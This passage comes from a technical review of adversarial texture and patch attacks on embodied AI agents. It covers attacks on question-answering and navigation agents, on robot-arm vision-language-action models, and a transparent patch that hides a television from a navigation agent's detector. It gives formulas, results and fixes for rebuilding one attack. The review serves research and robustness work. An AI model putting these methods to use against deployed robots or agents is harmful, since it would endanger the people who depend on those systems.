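$$\mathcal{L}(X;F,R)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(X,y;F,R,c)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{per}}(X,X^{\mathrm{adv}};R,c)\Big]$$

$X$ is the set of selected objects and $X^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the set of their altered versions. As in expectation over transformation, the objective averages over viewing conditions $c$ drawn from the distribution $C$ and includes a penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{per}}$ on the rendered difference. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to 1 and ran at most 60 steps of stochastic gradient descent.

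### What the view scores measure

The scores are a rough guide to what the agent relies on, because averaging within a feature map lets opposite effects cancel. If four cells have gradients of +0.8, +0.4, −0.6 and −0.6, the average is zero, although the answer is sensitive to all four.

Clipping also discards views that an attacker could use. The wall view's total is −0.5, so a pattern that strengthened all of its features would help the attack by making the correct answer less likely.

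The calculation resembles Grad-CAM, a common way of drawing heat maps of the image regions that influence a network's output. Grad-CAM multiplies the averaged gradients by the feature maps, so a pattern absent from the image doesn't contribute to the heat map. Liu and colleagues' score omits that multiplication, so a view can score highly because the answer would change if an absent pattern appeared in it.

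Dividing by the variance also makes the size of each texture update depend on the scale of the raw scores, though the ranking of the views stays the same. If all the raw scores in the example were ten times smaller, the variance would be a hundred times smaller and the weights ten times larger, so the sofa view would get 22.7 instead of 2.27. Dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would remove this dependence.

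### The sign of the update

Liu and colleagues aim to lower the probability of the correct answer, but the update as printed adds the gradient of that probability. This makes the correct answer more likely for any view with a positive weight.

The plus sign is probably a slip. The full objective adds a penalty for visible change, which makes sense only if the attacker minimises the whole expression. With a plus sign, minimising it would make $y$ more likely. Liu and colleagues define $y$ as the correct answer, object class or action, yet the agents' accuracy fell steeply under the attack. The plus sign would suit the navigation experiments if $y$ instead stood for the stop action, which the attacker tries to make more likely there.

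Replacing the plus with a minus still leaves negative weights. The normalised weights always average zero, so some are negative unless all the scores are equal. Keeping only the top three views can still leave negative weights. For example, if five views have clipped scores of 1.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, the three highest weights are 3.63, −0.40 and −1.08.

With the minus sign in place, a negative weight pushes the texture towards the correct answer in that view. Suppose that brightening one dot on the sofa raises the probability of "living room" at a rate of 0.4 in the doorway view and 0.1 in the sofa view. The attacker should darken the dot, since that hurts the agent in both views. The weighted total is

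$$-0.87\times0.4+2.27\times0.1\approx-0.12$$

Subtracting a negative number brightens the dot, which helps the agent in both views. If the weights were the clipped scores, 0.2 and 1.4, the total would be +0.22 and the attacker would correctly darken the dot.

This calculation assumes that each view has its own gradient, which is the sensible reading even though the printed gradient has no index $k$. If all views shared one gradient, the weights would only scale the object's total step. An object visible in all three example views would then have a total weight of zero, and its texture would never change.

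Liu and colleagues may have avoided the problem in practice. They write the normalised weights as $\bar{w}$ but the weights in the update as $\tilde{w}$, without giving a formula that connects the two. If $\tilde{w}$ rescales the weights of the selected views to positive numbers, the problem disappears. Or one large positive weight may usually have outweighed the negative ones. The equations don't show which of these happened, so anyone rebuilding the attack should subtract the gradient and use non-negative weights, such as the clipped scores.

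### Why the sofa changes as well as the chessboard

A chessboard could be in almost any room, so an agent asked which room it is in has to rely on the objects around it. In one example, a sofa and a laptop near the chessboard point to the living room, and repainting these two objects made the agent answer wrongly. In another, the agent was asked which room a cup was in. After Liu and colleagues repainted the cup, a chessboard and a sofa, it answered "bedroom" instead of "living room".

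Liu and colleagues call such surroundings contextual objects. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which of them matter, because the update covers everything in the selected views and an object with little influence on the answer has a small gradient.

How much the surroundings matter depends on the question. The agent's heat maps covered neighbouring objects for questions about a location or about what stood next to something, and mostly the object itself for questions about its colour. When Liu and colleagues repainted a mirror and a table, the agent answered "What color is the mirror?" with "black" instead of "white".

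Repainting an object can change the correct answer to a question about its colour. The limit of 32 levels out of 255 makes it unlikely that a white mirror would look black to a person, but a brown cabinet might look like another colour. The study in which online workers looked at altered objects doesn't resolve this, because it tested whether they recognised an object's category, not its colour.

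Attacking more objects also works better simply because it gives the attacker more pixels to alter. The limit applies to each colour value separately, so repainting the laptop doesn't reduce how far the attacker may change the sofa. If the chessboard covers 2% of the image and the sofa 20%, adding the sofa gives the attacker eleven times as many pixels. Some of the benefit that Liu and colleagues attribute to context may therefore come from the larger area. Comparing the sofa with an equally large but uninformative object, such as a blank wall panel, would help to separate the two effects.

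Five or six repainted objects are harder for a landlord or visitor to arrange than one. Yang and colleagues' attack on instruction-following agents changes only one object, so it is easier in this respect.

### Weighting frames by how fast the picture changes

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, choose important moments in another way. They attack vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. A separate, pretrained image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers $f_t$, and the weight of the frame depends on how quickly those numbers change:

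$$v_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\|f_{t+1}-f_{t-1}\|_2,\qquad \alpha_t=|v_t-v_{t-1}|$$

$$s_t=\max(\hat{v}_t,\hat{\alpha}_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(s_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(s_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The speed of change is $v_t$, and $\alpha_t$ measures how abruptly that speed changes. Hats mark quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the trajectory. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. At $\tau=0.5$, for example, a frame with a score of 0.9 gets about four times the weight of a frame with a score of 0.2. The attacker then looks for the texture that maximizes the weighted total difference between the arm's actions with that texture and its actions with the original object. The weights are always positive, so a larger difference in any frame increases the total.

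In a sample run of about 200 steps, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 as the arm reached for the object, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 while the arm carried the object and 0.20 when it put the object down. These five values add up to 1.99, but under the formula the weights of a whole run sum to 1, so the values must be on a different scale. The peak at the grasp is plausible, because an arm that misses its grasp can't complete the later steps.

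The weighting moderately improved the attack. OpenVLA, one of the models, failed in 24.1% of episodes without an attack, 82.1% when the attacker weighted all frames equally, and 88.1% with the weights described above. Random weights were less effective than equal ones, with a failure rate of 73.7%.

The weighting method in *Tex3D* may suit navigation less well, because a robot's view changes fastest when the robot turns, whether or not the turn matters. Habibpour and Afghah's couch-finding agent begins by turning a full circle, and those frames would probably get some of the highest weights in the episode. Liu and colleagues' scores avoid this problem because they depend on the agent's answer, not the camera's movement. However, an attacker can calculate the *Tex3D* weights without the target model's gradients, although the rest of the attack still needs them.

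### When the attack changes the trajectory

Both sets of weights require a recorded run, and a successful attack changes the run. For example, suppose that in the unaltered house the agent walks down the hallway into the living room, and the views close to the sofa score highest. The attacker fits a new texture to those views. But the sofa is also visible from the hallway, and when the agent sees the new texture from there, it turns into the kitchen and never reaches the views the attacker used. It may still answer wrongly, because its last five frames show a kitchen, or it may turn back and approach the sofa from an angle the attacker never considered.

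This is the closed-loop problem: the agent's views determine its actions, and its actions determine its later views. In the earlier notation, the image at step $t$ is $I_t=R(x,c_t)$, and the camera position inside $c_t$ itself depends on the texture $x$. The full effect of a texture change on the image is therefore

$$\frac{dI_t}{dx}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial c_t}\cdot\frac{dc_t}{dx}$$

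The term $\partial R/\partial x$ covers how the object looks from a given position, and the product covers how repainting the object moves the camera. An attacker who works from a fixed recording leaves the product out. The product is hard to calculate because most navigation agents choose from a few discrete actions. A slight change to the texture usually leaves every action the same, so $dc_t/dx$ is zero until one action flips and changes every later position at once.

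Recent attacks on robot arms often make the same simplification of optimising on recorded camera positions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a common setting in which the attacker knows every frame of the episode in advance and optimises a patch on all of them. The formula for this setting computes the attacked actions from the recorded frames, even after those actions have moved the arm elsewhere. The texture attack in *UniTexture* (2026) samples frames from demonstrations of the task and redraws only the object in them, so the camera positions stay as recorded.

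Liu and colleagues partly address the problem. They use five extra camera positions per object, which makes the texture less dependent on the recorded path. They also tested the textures in a closed loop, with the agent moving through the altered house, so the reported drop in accuracy already includes any harm or benefit from changed routes. The textures still worked when the agent started from other places. But Liu and colleagues describe no step in which the attacker runs the agent again in the partly repainted house, records the new views and recalculates the weights. The attack may therefore be weaker than it could be.

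In question answering, the correct answer "living room" is the same wherever the agent stands, so the attacker's target stays valid even if the chosen views and their weights go out of date. An attack on a route depends more on where the agent is. Yang and colleagues trained only on steps along the attacker's route, so after one missed turn the agent is in a place that the training didn't cover.

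Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, measured what a fixed recording costs the attacker. They tried to make a robot arm carry out a task of the attacker's choice, such as turning on a stove, while its user asked for something else. Their attack works in rounds:

1. Run the robot with the current perturbation and the user's instruction, and record the situations it reaches.
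2. For selected situations, give the same model the unaltered image and the attacker's instruction, and note what it would do.
3. Adjust the perturbation so that the robot does the same under the user's instruction.
4. Run the robot again and repeat.

On one model, a faint pattern over the whole camera image redirected the robot in 35.2% of episodes in new layouts when it was trained on fixed situations and targets, and in 54.8% when the situations and targets were refreshed after each round. With a small patch, refreshing them raised the share from 49.6% to 62.4%.

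Training on situations from earlier rounds as well as current ones made the full-image attack worse, with a success rate of 30.0%. Ye and colleagues suggest that earlier perturbations led the robot to places it no longer reaches under the current one. Concentrating on the point where the robot first strayed from a successful run of the attacker's task, while still training on the steps before it, helped most and raised the success rate to 79.6%.

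The attack that ran the robot needed about 50 runs per task but took roughly 89 minutes in total, compared with 396 minutes for the attack on recorded data, which used many more updates. However, the attack on recorded data did slightly better on one of the five models tested with patches.

These perturbations were fixed to the camera in simulation. The trajectory matters even more for a repainted sofa, because the agent can lose sight of it. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the sofa, a textured bottle on a table, seen by a camera on the wrist of a moving gripper whose task was to reach a soup can. During optimisation, they repeatedly ran the gripper for 10 steps with the current texture and used the camera views from those runs.

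Lee and colleagues' attack worked best when they began with distant views and gradually moved to close ones. The gripper then failed to reach the can in 81.8% of 500 test episodes, compared with 75.4% when they sampled all distances equally throughout and 69.4% when they began with close views. Only broad patches of colour are distinguishable from far away, and fine detail added later doesn't disturb them much. In the reverse order, broad patches added later blur the detail. Starting with distant views could also suit a sofa that an agent first sees from across the room.

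The attacker's goal made a much larger difference. The 81.8% figure is for a texture that drew the gripper towards the bottle, which kept the bottle in view. When the texture only had to make the gripper's actions as wrong as possible, the failure rate was 15.2%. The gripper went off course for a moment, the bottle left the camera's view, and the gripper recovered. A navigation agent could also recover after walking past a repainted sofa, unless the texture makes it stop or keeps it near the sofa.

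## What the spatiotemporal attack did to question-answering agents

In 2020, Liu and colleagues used their attack to compute one set of textures that would make a question-answering agent answer wrongly and another that would make it stop too early. The first set eliminated most of the agent's correct answers, and the second kept it close to where it had started. The agents were small and the houses were computer-generated, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

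### The agents and the questions

The main target was PACMAN, the agent that Das and colleagues built around a planner and a controller. Four small convolutional layers process its camera images. The agent moves forward by up to 25 centimetres or turns by 9 degrees at a time, and it must answer after 100 actions even if it hasn't chosen to stop. Liu and colleagues took the version trained further by reinforcement learning and used its weights to attack it.

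The questions came from EQA-v1 and followed four templates: which room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour the one in a named room is, and what is on, above, below or next to it. The test set had 933 questions about 58 houses. The agent started 10, 30 or 50 actions away from the object in the question. Many actions were turns, so even 50 actions away, the agent was on average less than six metres from the object.

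Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attack transferred to three agents whose weights they had not used. NAV-GRU has a different recurrent network for navigation, NAV-Reactive navigates without memory, and VIS-VGG processes images with VGG, a larger, standard image-recognition network.

### Less accurate than a model that can't see

A model can answer many EQA-v1 questions without looking at the house. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) reports that always giving the most common answer is right 17.15% of the time, while giving each question's most common answer in the training set is right 48.45% of the time. The second method works because all but six of the test questions also appear in the training set.

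| Accuracy | 10-step start | 30-step start | 50-step start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACMAN, unaltered houses | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| PACMAN, MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| PACMAN, Zeng and colleagues' attack | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
| PACMAN, Liu and colleagues' attack | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |
| Most common answer, no images | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Looking up the question, no images | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |

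PACMAN's scores in unaltered houses are close to the 50.21%, 42.26% and 40.76% that *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* reports, so the attacked copy of the agent was not unusually weak.

Under attack, the agent did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. If the textures had only hidden useful information, the agent could in principle have relied on the question alone and still answered correctly almost half the time. The textures must therefore have pushed it away from correct answers that the question alone would have suggested. The attack's loss is designed to do this, but the attacker has to know the correct answer.

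Images strongly influenced PACMAN's answers but did little to improve its accuracy. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, a PACMAN-style answering module scored 55.9% when given the last five frames of an ideal route, only about seven points more than looking up an answer from the question alone.

Some of the wrong answers were plausible. After Liu and colleagues changed the textures of a sink and its tap, the agent answered that the sink was in the kitchen instead of the bathroom.

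The spatiotemporal attack also worked against an agent for embodied visual recognition, a task in which the agent starts near a partly hidden object and moves to see it better before naming it. Textures computed with that agent's weights cut its accuracy from 89.91% to 18.32%. In one episode, repainting a table, a kettle, a microwave and a cabinet stopped the agent from recognising the cabinet. This drop is easier to interpret than the one in question answering because the task has no question that could give the answer away.

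### Transfer to the other agents

The attack worked almost as well on the three agents whose weights Liu and colleagues had not used. From 30-step starts, accuracy fell from 43.72% to 6.23% for NAV-GRU, from 43.73% to 5.25% for NAV-Reactive and from 45.81% to 4.84% for VIS-VGG.

The NAV-GRU and NAV-Reactive results are weak evidence that the attack transfers. As described, these two agents differ from PACMAN only in how they navigate, so their answering modules may be almost identical to the one attacked in PACMAN. VIS-VGG is a better test because it has a different image network.

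Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because the agents rely on similar views. For 32 questions, they compared the three views most important to PACMAN with the three most important to VIS-VGG, and 83.33% of them matched. If each agent's top three were chosen at random from the last five views, 60% would match on average, so the agreement is only about 23 percentage points above chance.

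### Making the agent stop

To attack navigation, Liu and colleagues computed textures that made the agent choose its stop action. In one house, they repainted two doors and a rug, and the agent stopped at the planner's fifth step. In another, they repainted a plant, a door and a window, and the agent stopped at the fourth step.

They report the agent's final distance from the target and its progress, meaning how much closer it ended than it began. The two add up to the starting distance. For PACMAN's 50-step starts:

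$$3.82+1.86=5.68\ \text{m (unaltered)},\qquad 5.58+0.10=5.68\ \text{m (attacked)}$$

In unaltered houses, the agent covered about a third of the distance to the target. Under attack, it ended an average of 10 centimetres closer than it started. It can't have advanced far in many episodes, even if retreats in others lowered the average, because its closest distance to the target at any point averaged 5.33 metres, only 35 centimetres nearer than the start.

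| PACMAN, average distance to target | 10-step start | 30-step start | 50-step start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1.15 m | 2.88 m | 5.68 m |
| At the end, unaltered | 1.05 m | 2.43 m | 3.82 m |
| At the end, attacked | 1.06 m | 3.19 m | 5.58 m |
| Closest point, unaltered | 0.26 m | 0.97 m | 1.99 m |
| Closest point, attacked | 0.90 m | 2.47 m | 5.33 m |

For 10-step starts, the final distance shows very little about the attack's effect, because the agent begins 1.15 metres from the target and normally ends only 10 centimetres closer. That leaves hardly any progress for an attack to prevent. The agent's closest point to the target is more informative. In an unaltered house the agent comes within 26 centimetres of the target and then moves away, but under attack it never gets that near. NAV-Reactive ended closer to the target under attack, at 1.22 metres instead of 1.37, probably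 because the textures kept it from wandering off.

The early stops are also more notable because PACMAN tends to walk past the target. Das and colleagues found that the version trained by reinforcement learning stopped on its own in only 32% of episodes that began 10 or 30 steps from the target, and in 24% of those that began 50 steps away. In the rest, it continued until it reached the action limit.

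The attacked figures for PACMAN's 30-step starts are slightly inconsistent. The final distance of 3.19 metres and progress of −0.39 metres imply a starting distance of 2.80 metres, but every other result for 30-step starts implies 2.88, so one of the two figures is probably slightly wrong. With either starting distance, the agent ended 30 to 40 centimetres farther from the target than it began. Stopping immediately would have left the distance unchanged, so in some episodes the agent must have walked the wrong way before stopping.

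Under attack, NAV-Reactive ended 5.70 metres from the target when it started 50 steps away, and it never came much closer. The reactive agent described by Das and colleagues has no stop action. Either Liu and colleagues added one, or the textures kept the agent from making progress in some other way, such as by making it turn on the spot.

The low accuracy described earlier comes from the other set of textures, so early stopping did not cause it. An agent that stopped in the hallway might still answer many questions correctly, since looking up the question alone gives the right answer to almost half of them.

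### Reusing the same textures

Liu and colleagues tested whether the textures also work when the attacker can't predict the question or the starting point. They computed textures for one question and one route, saved the altered house, and then changed either the question or the route.

| Accuracy | 10-step start | 30-step start | 50-step start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered house | 51.42% | 42.68% | 39.15% |
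| Same question and start | 6.05% | 3.98% | 3.52% |
| New question about the same object | 10.17% | 8.13% | 7.98% |
| Same question, new start | 8.19% | 7.26% | 7.14% |

Roughly nine-tenths of the drop in accuracy remained in both tests. This is plausible for new starting positions because the agent answers from its last five frames, and different routes to the same table can end with the same repainted furniture in view.

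The results for new questions are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues give an example in which they computed the textures for a question about a table's colour and then asked what was next to the table. A question-only model in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* answered 53.31% of colour questions correctly but only 9.09% of questions about what is on or next to something. If many of the new questions were about what is on or next to an object, PACMAN might have answered them badly without any attack. Liu and colleagues give only one row of scores for unaltered houses, so we can't separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the new questions. The new questions were also always about the same object, so the results don't show whether changing a sofa's textures would spoil an answer about a piano in another room.

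The test with new starting points measured the agents' answers but not whether they stopped early. A texture that makes an agent stop near its starting point has to be visible from there, so this effect may depend much more on where the agent starts than the effect on answers does.

### How many views and objects, and which questions

Liu and colleagues varied the number of views from which they chose objects, using 30-step starts. The navigation attack was nearly at its strongest with three views. Adding views helped the question-answering attack less, because the extra views mostly showed the same objects. When they kept three views and raised the number of repainted objects from one to six, the attack improved up to about five objects, which is roughly how many three views contain.

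Repainting several objects instead of one made the most difference for questions about an object's location or what was on it. For these questions, Liu and colleagues report a figure of 28.51% when they repainted a single object and 4.67% when they also repainted the surrounding objects. For colour questions, the figures are 9.88% and 3.56%.

These figures make sense as the accuracy that remained after the attack, although the paper calls them attack success rates. If they were success rates, repainting several objects would have been less effective than repainting one, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Read as accuracy, the two figures for several objects, 4.67% and 3.56%, lie on either side of PACMAN's overall accuracy of 4.26%.

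Repainting the surrounding objects as well lowered accuracy by another 24 percentage points on location questions but only 6 on colour questions. A larger repainted area should strengthen the attack on both kinds of question, so area alone doesn't easily explain the difference. However, accuracy on colour questions was already below 10% and couldn't fall much further. In relative terms, repainting the surroundings removed 84% of the remaining correct answers about location and 64% of those about colour. This gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest, but it still supports the idea that the agent uses context to work out which room it is in.

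### Texture against shape

Changing an object's texture reduced the agent's accuracy much more than changing its shape. When the agent started 30 steps from its target, with the same limit on how far the rendered image could change, accuracy fell from 44.19% to 4.26% with altered textures and to 27.14% with altered shapes. But altered shapes misled the online workers who named the objects far more often than altered textures did.

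Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutional networks relying on local texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The renderer may also have contributed. Its gradients for shape are only approximate, so the attack may have been worse at finding harmful shapes than harmful colours.

The workers' answers suggest that weak gradients aren't the full explanation, because the changes in shape were large enough to confuse people. But the comparison between people and agents is rough. The workers chose from five options, so guessing would have been right about 20% of the time, not far below their 32.7% for altered shapes. They never saw the objects unaltered, so it's unclear how recognisable the original computer models were. Unlike the workers, the agent could also get clues from the wording of the question.

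### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data so that the model learns to give the right output despite the attack. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of PACMAN with adversarial textures and another with Gaussian noise, which is random variation in colour. They tested both copies and the ordinary agent on 110 questions in five houses, computing new adversarial textures against each agent.

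| Training | Accuracy, adversarial textures | Accuracy, random noise | Final distance, adversarial textures | Final distance, random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5.67% | 22.14% | 1.39 m | 1.20 m |
| With random noise | 8.49% | 32.90% | 1.32 m | 1.09 m |
| With adversarial textures | 23.56% | 38.87% | 1.17 m | 1.01 m |

Against adversarial textures, adversarial training raised the number of correct answers from about 6 to about 26 out of 110. The gain is too large to be explained by chance, although with so few questions, the resulting accuracy of 23.56% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty is probably greater because questions about the same house share furniture. The adversarially trained agent did better than the noise-trained one even against noise, but the gap is only about seven questions and could be due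 to chance.

The trained agent was still very vulnerable to attack. Its accuracy under attack was about half of what PACMAN normally achieves in unaltered houses, and training improved navigation by 22 centimetres, less than one forward step. The test textures were made with the same method and limit as the training textures, so a different attack might work better. The comparison also doesn't include unaltered houses, where adversarial training often makes a model less accurate.

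Random noise did much less damage than the adversarial textures, even though it was larger. Its standard deviation was 0.38, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 97 of 255 levels and three times the adversarial limit. With this noise, the ordinary agent still answered 22.14% of questions correctly. In *Tex3D*, Chen and colleagues found that robot arms also coped fairly well with noise and simple colour changes but failed much more often with adversarial textures. An agent that passes a test with random noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

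### Later criticism and the problem of repeating the experiment

Yang and colleagues say this attack differs from their work on instruction-following agents in three ways: it used synthetic language, took place in unrealistic scenes, and targeted the agent's answers rather than its path. The first two points are fair, since the questions came from templates and the houses were artificial. The third overlooks the early-stop attack. Yang and colleagues also tested their own stop attack in scanned buildings, with instructions written by people.

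Repeating the original experiment would be difficult. Das and colleagues took the houses in EQA-v1 from a collection called SUNCG, which *3D Semantic Scene Completion* (2021) reports is no longer available because of copyright infringement. *3D-FRONT* (2020) presents a replacement with professionally designed rooms and textured furniture, which would suit an attack on surfaces. But researchers would have to write new questions and retrain the agents, so the result would be a new experiment rather than a replication.

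The agents have changed even more than the houses. PACMAN's image network has four convolutional layers, while the question-answering agent that Garg and colleagues tested in 2026 runs on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. The results for PACMAN don't show how such a model would respond to a repainted sofa. Size alone is unlikely to protect it, because the textures in *Tex3D* made large robot-control models fail in up to 96.7% of episodes. However, Chen and colleagues computed those textures with the models' own gradients, and the robot arms had to handle the repainted objects, whereas a navigation agent may only pass them.

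A new test would also need questions that a model can't answer without images. In the benchmark by Garg and colleagues, a model given no images correctly answered 65.0% of questions about which room something was in, helped by a prompt that named the target room. It correctly answered only 28.4% of questions about how many rooms the route passed through.

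## Hiding a goal object from an agent that can look again

An agent searching for a television can miss it from the doorway and still find it from beside the sofa. An attacker who wants to hide the television therefore has to fool the agent's object detector throughout an episode. Chen and colleagues tried to do this with a partly transparent patch on the object. The patch hid the television from the detector in nearly every test view, but the agent still found it in 60% of episodes. They published the attack in 2024, and in a 2025 revision they tested more kinds of object and reported a smaller average effect.

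### What the agent remembers

The agent they attacked is PEANUT (Zhai and Wang, 2022). At each step, the detector Mask R-CNN outlines the objects in the colour image, and PEANUT uses depth readings to convert the outlined pixels into points in space. It then flattens these points into a floor plan with cells 5 centimetres wide and a separate layer for each object category. A television one metre wide covers a row of about 20 cells.

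While the television layer is empty, a second network predicts from the floor plan where a television might be. It has learned from other buildings how furniture tends to be arranged, for example that sofas often face televisions. The agent then heads for the place with the highest value of

$$e^{-d/\lambda}\,z$$

where $z$ is the predicted probability of a television, $d$ is the walking distance and $\lambda$ is 5 metres. A place 1 metre away with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.25, while a place 5 metres away with a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.18, so the agent checks the nearer one first.

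A single correct detection can be enough to end the search. PEANUT's mapping procedure comes from SemExp, the agent in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020). As soon as any cell in SemExp's map is marked with the goal category, the agent heads for the marked cells. In one of Zhai and Wang's examples, PEANUT detects a toilet at step 49 and finishes the episode at step 61.

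A missed detection can also have a lasting effect. Zhai and Wang trained the prediction network to output zero for areas the agent has already explored. If the detector misses the patched television when the agent looks at it, the map shows an explored area without a television, and the agent searches elsewhere. It then gets another look only if its route brings the television back into view.

### Where to put the cameras

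The attacker has to train the patch before knowing which route the agent will take, which is why Chen and colleagues used rings of virtual cameras. If the object's centre is $(c_x,c_y,c_z)$ and a circle of radius $r$ holds $N$ cameras, camera $i$ is at

$$\mathbf{p}_i(r)=\left(c_x+r\cos\frac{2\pi i}{N},\;\;c_y,\;\;c_z+r\sin\frac{2\pi i}{N}\right)$$

For example, eight cameras on a circle with a radius of 2 metres are 45 degrees apart, and circles with other radii add nearer and farther views. The attacker then runs Mask R-CNN on each view of the unaltered object and keeps the views in which the detector's confidence is at least 0.5. This removes cameras behind the television or inside a wall, where there is no detection to suppress. Chen and colleagues call this procedure object-aware sampling.

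The formula keeps every camera level with the object's centre. PEANUT's robot is 0.88 metres tall, so it sees a television from below if the screen's centre is 1.5 metres above the floor. From a metre away, the angle is about 32 degrees, quite different from any of the training views.

The filter also assumes that the attacker can ignore views in which the detector already misses the object, but a patch could make the object easier to detect in some of them. The detector missed the unaltered television in 19.01% of test views, but only 15.70% when the television carried a random pattern at 60% opacity. The difference is only four views and may be chance, but the training would not reveal the effect if it were real.

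### Texture first, opacity second

The attack tries to increase a weighted sum of Mask R-CNN's errors:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\sum_k \beta_k L_k$$

Mask R-CNN has separate error terms $L_k$ for labeling an object, drawing a box around it and outlining its pixels, and the weights $\beta_k$ set how much each term counts. For hiding a television, the labeling error probably matters most, since a slightly misplaced outline still puts a television on the map. The map's television layer also stays empty if the detector labels the television a mirror, so the attack doesn't have to make the detector miss the object completely.

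The patch is a grid of 512 by 512 dots, each with three colour values and an opacity. Chen and colleagues started with random colours and the same opacity everywhere. They trained the colours first, then the opacity with the colours fixed.

They avoided training both together because they wanted the colours to fool the detector and the opacity to make the patch less noticeable. The blending formula $I=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)s$, with patch colour $p$, opacity $\alpha$ and surface colour $s$, suggests another reason. Its derivatives are

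$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial p}=\alpha,\qquad \frac{\partial I}{\partial \alpha}=p-s$$

If the opacity fell to 0.1 early in training, any change to the colour would have only a tenth of its full effect on the image. The right direction to change the opacity also depends on whether the dot is brighter or darker than the surface, which is determined by chance while the colours are still random.

The opacity stage uses the same method as the colour stage, and Chen and colleagues describe no term that rewards transparency. This second stage therefore makes the patch less visible only where that also helps to fool the detector. Chen and colleagues judged the result from sample images, in which the final patch looks more natural. They acknowledge that someone still needs to test how noticeable it is to people in real settings.

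They also tested patches with the same opacity throughout. The figures are the share of views in which the detector missed the television:

| Opacity | Random colours | Trained colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 24.79% | 22.31% |
| 0.4 | 21.49% | 71.90% |
| 0.6 | 15.70% | 90.91% |
| 0.8 | 29.75% | 87.60% |

At an opacity of 0.2, which Chen and colleagues describe as nearly invisible, the trained patch worked no better than a random one, so the attack needs a patch that people could see, at least if the opacity is uniform.

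### How often the detector missed the television

The paper's attack success rate (ASR) is measured per view rather than per episode, and only for the television. It also includes views in which the detector misses the television even without an attack.

| What is on the television | ASR per view | Views missed, out of 121 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 19.01% | 23 |
| Random patch | 29.75% | 36 |
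| Patch trained on one view | 74.38% | 90 |
| Camouflage over the whole object | 85.12% | 103 |
| Patch trained on 20 views | 89.26% | 108 |
| Patch trained on 20 views, then opacity trained | 98.35% | 119 |

The camouflage adapts Liu and colleagues' texture attack to train on many views. With the final patch, the detector missed the television in 96 of the 98 views in which it normally found it.

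The revised paper reports 100 test views, but 98.35% of 100 isn't a whole number of views. All of these percentages match whole numbers out of 121, the number of views given in an earlier version. In a separate test of the method's components, the one-view patch scores 73.55% and the final patch 99.17%, and both differ from the table by one view. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, but they show that a difference of a percentage point means very little here.

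Some of the test views also can't have passed the filter that Chen and colleagues describe, because the detector didn't find the unaltered television in them.

### Results over whole episodes

In simulated HM3D buildings, the patch lowered PEANUT's average success rate from 94.85% to 72.46%. The rate fell from 100% to 60% for televisions but didn't change for beds. For plants, camouflage covering the whole object worked better than the patch.

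Size and shape may explain some of this. A patch covers a smaller share of a bed than of a television, so the detector can still recognise the bed by its pillows and frame. A plant has few flat surfaces for a patch, but camouflage can recolour every leaf.

The first version's abstract reported a drop of about 40%, but that version tested only a television, in the single scene used to compute the patch. The lower average in the revised paper summarizes the attack better, although the 40-point drop is the right figure to compare with the per-view results, since those also cover only the television.

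For the television, the earlier version also shows how much longer the agent searched. Success weighted by path length (SPL) fell from 63.03% to 14.81%. Dividing each figure by the corresponding SR gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, which fell from 0.63 to about 0.25. So when the agent found the patched television, its path was typically about four times as long as necessary, compared with about 1.6 times without the patch. The agent's average distance from success rose from 0.04 to 1.68 metres. If the successful episodes still averaged 0.04 metres, the failed ones ended about 4.1 metres away on average.

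The episodes in Chen and colleagues' experiment were unusually easy. Even under attack, PEANUT succeeded more often in them than the 64% that Zhai and Wang report for it on the HM3D test set. Ordinary detection errors already cause some of PEANUT's failures. On 500 validation episodes, giving the agent perfect outlines of the goal objects raised its SR from 63.8% to 75.6%. In harder episodes, a patch would probably reduce SR by less, because the agent would more often fail before it saw the patched object.

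The number of episodes is also unclear. One success rate is 93.75%, or 15 out of 16, so the number of episodes behind it must be a multiple of 16 and can't be 100. If it was 16, a single episode would change the rate by more than six points. The television's 60% could also come from a small sample. With 20 episodes, for example, its margin of error would be about 21 points in either direction.

Chen and colleagues didn't test the patch physically. They suggest printing it on transparent paper with a laser printer and sticking it to the object, but say that patches with trained opacity still need better printing methods. A dark television screen would be especially difficult. Ordinary laser printers have no white toner, and coloured toner on clear film mostly filters light instead of reflecting it, so the bright parts of the patch would look dark against the screen. If the television was on,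 its changing picture would also show through. The simulated episodes don't test any of this, and they used a different renderer from the one Chen and colleagues used to train the patch.

### Why one clear look can be enough

A detector that misses the television in 98.35% of views sounds almost blind, but an agent can get many views in an episode. Suppose it gets 40 looks at the television, and the chance of a miss is the same each time and doesn't depend on the other looks. The chance that the detector misses it every time is

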